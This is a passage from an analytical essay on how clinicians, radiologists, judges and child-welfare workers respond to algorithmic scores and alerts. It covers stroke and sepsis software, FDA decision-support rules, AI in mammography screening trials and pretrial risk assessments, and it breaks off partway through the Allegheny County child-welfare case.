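Smaller hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy saved more time than the Houston hospitals. NHS England associates the software with a 64-minute reduction in the time between a patient's arrival at such a hospital and departure for another. This period includes finding a specialist, sharing the scan and arranging an ambulance, so there is more delay to remove.

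*NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that patients whose scans went through the software were 57% more likely to have a thrombectomy and more likely to be in good condition at discharge. But doctors may have used the software more often for patients who already looked suitable for the procedure. A randomised trial could have settled this, but stroke centres throughout England had such software by summer 2024, more than a year before the study came out.

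Two smaller studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the software. One of them, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, covers 970 patients and reports that the median time from scan to thrombectomy in Gothenburg fell from 47 minutes to 35. The study has no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the three-year study period could account for some of the change.

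*CATalyze-AI* followed 265 patients at two hospitals where neurologists advise by video or telephone. The neurologists kept the final decision on whether to transfer a patient. With the software flagging scans, the time from scan to transfer request fell by about 7 minutes, but the study's main measure, the time from arrival to request, did not clearly change. Thrombectomy still began 31 minutes sooner after arrival. Most of that reduction must have come after the neurologist requested the transfer, when the software no longer had a role.

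### Sepsis scores and the doctor's own suspicion

A specialist can check a stroke alert by looking at the artery on the scan, but no single image shows sepsis. Doctors infer it from signs such as blood pressure, laboratory results and a suspected infection, and many other conditions produce similar signs.

The electronic health records company Epic released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, an independent test from 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value).

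The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after such an order may look accurate in the records but does not lead to an earlier decision. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. That figure was 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

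Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 82–92% of the time, depending on the health system, against 65–84% for the old one. It remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. When it correctly flagged sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs.

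That lead could be useful, but the study did not test whether patients did better. It counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could raise its own chance of being counted as correct, although sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched versions. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score.

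### Alert fatigue

With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version had a positive predictive value of 13–26%, roughly double that of the first. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts, or miss many more cases, than it expected.

Those percentages count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so staff may see repeated alerts for the same person. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, finding each such patient would take between 1 hour 45 minutes and almost 3 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts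 for every true one, which its authors thought hospitals probably could not sustain.

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts that they stop attending to them. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 13% of both its true and its false alerts, it brings only about 8% of cases to their attention. Such a model has little authority in practice, but that doesn't mean clinicians are carefully judging its alerts.

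Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours. This reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Hospitals can also turn the system off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The study also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital has too few staff to act on them.

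### What the TREWS comparison can prove

Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. At the clinicians' request, one hospital's version raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

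Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of TREWS in 2022. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The result is encouraging, but every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it does not show how patients would have fared without one. Doctors also do not choose at random which patients to respond to quickly.

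Suppose 1,000 patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Suppose also responding quickly has no effect on survival.

| | Prompt confirmation | Deaths | Late confirmation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Confusing symptoms | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
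| Total | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the group whose alerts were answered promptly, even though the faster responses saved no lives. A well-staffed ward could produce a similar gap if its nurses answered alerts sooner and also gave better care in general. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if the records include them. The bias can also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

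Withholding the alert from some patients or wards at random would avoid this bias. A cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand did something similar, comparing a machine-learning alert with usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, against about 60% under usual care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up a decision. But the figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they don't show whether the alert also led doctors to give antibiotics to people who did not need them.

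### When decision support becomes a medical device

Wong and colleagues note that US hospitals commonly install sepsis models without first testing them on their own patients. It therefore matters whether a regulator has examined the software before hospitals buy it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

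| | What exempt software does | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor | A program that looks for a stroke on a CT scan |
| Criterion 2 | Displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline | A program that detects an irregular heartbeat in an electrical recording |
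| Criterion 3 | Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Criterion 4 | Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | An alarm for sepsis |

Whether software meets Criterion 1 depends on its input. A single blood-glucose result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern, and a program that analyses them is a device. A program may be able to avoid regulation if it summarises a radiologist's written findings, but not if it analyses the scan itself. Stroke detection software is therefore a device even though a specialist reviews the images and makes the decision. Hospitals may still use such software, and the software in the Houston trial already had FDA clearance.

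For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show the clinician any missing information about the patient. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. FDA considers the program a device because the clinician cannot see which information it used or which factors most influenced the recommendation. FDA may expect some developers to test whether users can understand such explanations. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and it does not require anyone to measure the switch rate or check whether clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation.

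FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. It did not seek public comment first, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The clearest relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version expected a list of options, but FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not explained how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate.

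The revision did much less for software used in urgent decisions. In 2022, FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, although critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. FDA has now moved the restriction to Criterion 4 because, it says, a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

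The outcome for urgent software is nearly the same. FDA's leniency toward single recommendations doesn't help, because it applies only to software that meets Criterion 4. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from test results and smoking history may go unregulated, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that advises sending a stroke patient to a major centre is also a device, even if it works from the radiologist's written findings rather than the scan. FDA lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device.

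Covington notes that FDA has not defined "time-critical", so it is still unclear how urgent a decision must be to qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interprets FDA's examples as including recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours. Cooley also objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work.

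The FDA's concern about time is reasonable, but a clinician may also be unable to review alerts because there are too many of them. A stroke specialist with only a few minutes can still open the scan and look for the blockage, while a nurse with several hours to respond to sepsis alerts may be unable to examine the patients if there are 35 alerts.

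## AI readers in breast cancer screening

Radiologists in breast cancer screening have too many normal images to read. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, typically every 18 months to three years. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. If either finds something doubtful, radiologists can meet to agree on whether to recall her for further tests.

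The second reader finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 examinations for each additional cancer, which takes around 45 hours at 50 examinations an hour. The pressure to automate comes from the number of images rather than from urgency, since screening results are not needed within minutes, as they are for stroke patients.

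### Marks on the image

Older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on the mammogram. A radiologist still read every image and decided what to do about each mark, so the software determined only which spots might get a second look.

Even in this limited role, CAD had drawbacks. Lång and colleagues cite a US study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced CAD. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never become dangerous. The increase could be due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that the results did not justify using CAD in screening.

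### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Newer software also gives the whole examination a score. In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), that score determined how many radiologists read the images. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

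In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked and then switched on marks showing suspicious spots. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously false, but the software could not recall anyone itself.

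| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers among these | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers among these | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
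| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and had almost the same number of false positives. Most of the additional findings were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Interval cancers are a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because some cancers would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the group screened without AI (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to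 show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate.

The interval rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, but the AI group had about 65 more diagnoses. Some of these may be cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years, some may be harmless cancers, and some of the difference may be due to chance. The higher sensitivity is ambiguous in the same way, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success.

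Radiologists often disagreed with the software's strongest warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk. The score had more influence over how many radiologists read each examination. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 92% of examinations went to a single reader based on the score. Nobody else looked at the images unless that reader referred a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it.

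The researchers showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions, expecting them to recall fewer women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. The trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. The radiologists also worked at a single centre, and most had years of experience.

### Moving the threshold

Lång and colleagues give the results at each score for those first 39,996 women, so the effect of a different threshold can be calculated. The table below assumes that two radiologists still read the 306 examinations that the software failed to score, and that the number of consensus meetings stays the same. The last column compares the number of readings with the 83,231 in the group without AI.

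| Scores read by two radiologists | Images with one human reader | Cancers found among them | Total readings | Reduction in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,690 | 244 | 43,470 | 47.8% |
| 10 (the trial's rule) | 36,815 | 36 | 46,345 | 44.3% |
| 9 and 10 | 33,603 | 13 | 49,557 | 40.5% |
| 8 to 10 | 30,464 | 6 | 52,696 | 36.7% |

Having a second radiologist read the examinations with a score of 9 would add 3,212 readings, or about 64 hours of work. Radiologists reading alone already found 23 cancers in this group. The benefit would come from finding cancers they missed, and the trial cannot show how many there were.

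The choice among these thresholds affects who gets a second reader much more than it affects the workload. About three quarters of the examinations scored 7 or lower, so most of the reduction in workload remains even if two radiologists read every examination that scored above 7.

The software's designers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but 21% received a score of 1 and only 7.2% a score of 10. If a tenth had scored 10, about 1,100 more women would have had a second reader.

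### Replacing the second reader

In MASAI, a second radiologist still read the most suspicious images. In another approach, software replaces the second reader for all images. If the remaining radiologist sees nothing, the case is closed when the software's score is low and goes to a consensus meeting when it is high, where people decide whether to recall the woman. The software therefore cannot recall a woman, but if it and the radiologist both miss a cancer, nobody else will catch it.

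The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI software as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, both radiologists read each examination without knowing the software's result, and any case the software scored above a threshold went to consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design let the researchers compare different pairs of readers. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

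Later results from national programmes are also favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. But a meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, urges caution about such before-and-after comparisons.

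*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial of software as the second reader. The trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites, more than six times as many women as in MASAI.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* reports 11 cancers found with AI support in Aberdeen, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening of 10,889 women. However, a coding error kept the images of 4,992 other women from reaching the software, and its exclusion criteria ruled out another 10.4% of examinations. A programme that replaces its second readers with AI still needs enough radiologists to read the images the software does not read.

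### "Normal" tags in Germany

Germany's national guideline requires two radiologists to read each examination independently. The PRAIM study kept both readers but offered them software that tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone read them. The software also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist cleared an examination the software had rated highly suspicious.

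*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The study was not randomised, and statistical adjustment changed its results. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, sometimes after seeing the tag. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in it and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 per 1,000 with AI against 6.0 without), and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The authors' affiliations include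 Vara, the company that makes the software.

The safety net directly measures the switch rate, because it appears only after a radiologist has reached the opposite conclusion. Radiologists saw it 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times (48%). Of those 1,077 women, 204 had cancer. It will take two or three years of follow-up to learn whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

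The normal tag, by contrast, shows the radiologist the software's answer first. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged images may be easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (1.3 per 10,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) in the comparison group. These cancer counts are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the difference, but so could less careful reading of images already tagged as normal.

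### The case for leaving images unread

Radiologists almost never find a cancer in examinations that the AI scores low. If they also spend only seconds on each one, it is unclear why they should read them at all. In MASAI's first 39,996 AI-supported screenings, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only one for about every 5,000 with a score of 7 or lower. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would read for about 100 hours to find one of these cancers.

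Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes in its account of the trial. Demand for them is likely to grow, because guidelines now recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies as well. Lång and colleagues estimate that the readings saved among those first women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

There is also a financial incentive to stop having people read images with scores of 1 to 7. The software scored about 40,000 examinations and saved 36,886 readings, or 0.92 readings per examination. On reading costs alone, it pays for itself if scoring an examination costs less than 92% of the cost of a radiologist's reading. If nobody read images with scores of 1 to 7, the saving would rise to about 1.68 readings per examination, making the software worth nearly twice as much to the programme without any improvement in its accuracy.

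Those who favor letting software clear some images without a radiologist can also point to its accuracy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which one system alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. Human reading also leads to unnecessary tests. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 259 women with risk scores of 1 to 7, and only six of them had cancer.

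Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations in PRAIM, reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In an earlier simulation in Córdoba, Spain, the software alone cleared the least suspicious examinations and also automatically recalled women with highly suspicious examinations whom radiologists had not recalled, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

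Researchers in Córdoba have since tested the first part of this idea in AITIC, a prospective trial of 31,301 women. The software cleared low-risk examinations on its own, and radiologists double read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this left about two thirds of examinations unread and raised detection by 15%. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, whereas the PRAIM calculation had predicted a fall. According to an abstract in *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, standard double reading took place in parallel, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

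### Rare misses and changing software

MASAI's six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 were spread across that range, with one each at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Even a programme that left only the lowest score unread would therefore have missed one cancer among 8,381 women. Six of 244 cancers is a small share, but the six include only those that a single radiologist noticed.

Radiologists consider some information that is not in the image. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that left images unread would need another way for a person to consider those symptoms.

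A screening programme would also have trouble noticing if the software became less accurate. If radiologists checked a random sample of 10,000 unread images, they would find about two cancers at MASAI's rate. If the rate doubled, they would find about four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In a sample of 50,000, the numbers would be about 10 and 20, which would usually be enough for the programme to notice, but reading that sample would take 1,000 hours.

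Waiting for interval cancers costs less but takes years. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. Software can change much faster. During PRAIM's 20 months, the company updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on them. These tests would reveal some faults before release, but not those caused by changes in the clinics.

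Accuracy can also change when software moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 National Health Service sites, where the threshold needed recalibration because the data differed from earlier data. The meta-analysis of ten years of research found that software ranked a woman with cancer above one without it about 89% of the time on average, but the figure at a new site could plausibly range from 73% to 96%. It concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader where programmes test it locally, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

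### Approval and responsibility

US and European regulators allow software to assist radiologists. Transpara has FDA approval and a CE mark, which products need for sale in the European Union, and the software used in PRAIM also has CE certification. *When the Robot Says "You're Fine" and Is Actually Right* (2026) claims that no system has approval for fully autonomous screening decisions and that every cleared device is labelled for assistive use only. The source is a blog post, not a regulator's statement, so it is weak evidence of what the rules permit.

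Device approval does not determine how many people must read an image. The MASAI trial used approved software to remove the second reader from most examinations, but the German guideline requires two radiologists regardless of what the software can do. For images to go unread by any radiologist, Germany would have to change that guideline, and software would have to be approved for that use.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed cancer if no radiologist had read the image. Others can examine a radiologist's judgement, but in this case the decision would have come from the score and the threshold, and responsibility might fall on the manufacturer, the screening programme or the doctor who runs the programme. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the recall decision with radiologists satisfies established legal requirements, whereas software reading alone faces legal and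 ethical uncertainty.

Fear of liability may keep radiologists signing off on every image, but it does not guarantee that they read each one carefully. The viewer used in PRAIM, for example, has a list of only the examinations tagged as normal, shown one after another so that radiologists can read them faster.

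## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Judges and child-welfare workers often make decisions that go against the risk scores they receive. A judge still has to decide every case, whereas in breast screening a score could determine whether a second radiologist looked at an image. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that these tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It is less clear whether officials are right when they disagree with the scores.

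### From a prediction to a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go free until the case ends, and on what conditions. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to leave jail. Judges ordinarily consider the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It calculates these from the person's age and criminal history, including earlier failures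 to appear, and does not use race or gender.

A separate decision table turns the scores into a recommendation. The scores mean the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own table, based on its resources and tolerance for risk. One county could therefore recommend release and another cash bail for people with identical scores. The table functions as a threshold, and local officials choose it in advance.

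The scores predict what people will do if the judge releases them without bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not predict how bail would change that behavior. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of arrest if released without bail, and bail would cut the risk to 10% for the first but leave it at 30% for the second. Both get the same score, but the judge has a reason to impose bail only on the first. For some people, bail may even be counterproductive. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation to impose bail may therefore accept the prediction but doubt that bail would help.

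### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has used an algorithm to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that after a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. The rise was larger among defendants rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

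Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations that judges received changed but the risk predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50%, which would take a judge from 20 lenient decisions in 100 to 30, for example. Judges already had the risk information, so the recommendations did more than inform them about risk. The data end in 2013, so the estimate does not show how much of this effect lasted until 2016.

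Albright's explanation is that judges suffer less for a visible mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation has some "cover". The recruiting director described a similar incentive, feeling a need to defend a choice only when it departed from the software's. A recommendation can therefore gain authority in practice even if it gives the official no new information.

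Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier version of Albright's work, which found that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often. The racial gap could therefore have grown even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike, because white defendants more often came before judges who accepted lenient recommendations.

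### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers withheld the score from the judge in about half of the cases. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The trial assigned cases this way from mid-2017 until the end of 2019.

In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area, and a prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal history. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

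*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In the table, "release" means a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. Some people given a signature bond stay in jail for other reasons, and some people given cash bail pay it and leave.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
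|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Showing the score therefore removed just under a fifth of the disagreements. This is close to a switch rate, but nobody recorded a first judgement in each case, and the figure would not show any cases in which the score pushed the judge away from the recommendation.

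With the score, the judge imposed bail less often where the table recommended release and more often where it recommended bail, so the overall rate hardly changed, going from 25.2% of cases without the score to 25.6% with it. The first analysis, by Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect, with hints that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men rated as risky.

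The score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one judge, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and covers about 40% of the trial's cases. The version that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) published under the same title still uses interim data.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In this analysis, a judge can err by releasing somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, or by imposing bail on somebody who would have done neither without it. Researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody knows what the people given bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

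Random assignment solves part of it. The counts below come from the first analysis, with arrest for a new crime as the outcome.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, later arrested | 224 | 213 |
| Released, not arrested | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Suppose that *N* people in every 1,000 would avoid arrest if released. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the cases were divided at random. Without the score, the judge released 524 of these people and set unnecessary bail for the other *N* − 524. With the score, the judge released 531, so seven fewer people received unnecessary bail, whatever *N* is. There were also 11 fewer releases followed by an arrest. Together, that is 18 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, a difference that chance could easily produce.

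Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case by itself. In the group without the score, the judge's decision differed from the table's recommendation in 284 cases. The judge released 195 people for whom the recommendation was bail, and researchers can see what those people did. The other 89 people received bail when the recommendation was release, and researchers don't know what they would have done without it.

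Suppose 60 of the 195 were later arrested. The judge was then right in 135 of these cases and the table in 60. To be right more often than the judge overall, the table would have to be right in at least 83 of the other 89 cases, meaning that no more than six of those people would have been arrested after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for each outcome. They narrowed the limits by using both groups, since the judge released some people in one group who resembled people given bail in the other.

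Following the table alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. When the outcome was violent crime, it would also have led to significantly more mistakes overall. The researchers then gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and prompted it to choose between release and bail, and its choices were also harsher than the judge's.

These results are stronger evidence against the county's decision table than against the predictions behind it. The table recommended bail in 36% of cases, but only 25% of people were later arrested for any new crime and 5% for a violent one. If violent crime is the only concern, and requiring bail needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who is later arrested for a violent crime, releasing everyone without bail would be right about 95% of the time. A more lenient table could have reduced unnecessary bail without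 changing the scores.

The comparison also depends on how serious each mistake is. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by such a crime. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. Below those values the data do not settle the question, and the data did not favour the score alone at any value the researchers tried.

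### Harsher judges in Utah

In June 2026, Imai and colleagues published data on 9,855 first arrests from a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges were much harsher than the recommendations. The judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They had the charges, the police officer's account, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA.

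Where the table recommended release, judges who had not seen it imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, and judges who had seen it still did so about 72% of the time. Judges' overall agreement with the table rose from roughly 42% to 48%, about the same gain as in Dane County, but this time the changes did not cancel out, and the share of people released rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. With almost 5,000 people in each group, that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

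The Utah trial therefore shows that a score can noticeably change decisions even when judges still reject most of its lenient recommendations. It also casts some doubt on the explanation that judges in Dane County may have reasonably trusted a hearing with two lawyers over the score, because judges in Utah had no hearing and moved toward the recommendations by a similar amount. This is weak evidence, since the two places differ in many other ways.

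### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what officials do when a score is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in". In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child, it estimates the chance of another report and the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. It converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case.

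If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low, usually by a small amount. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

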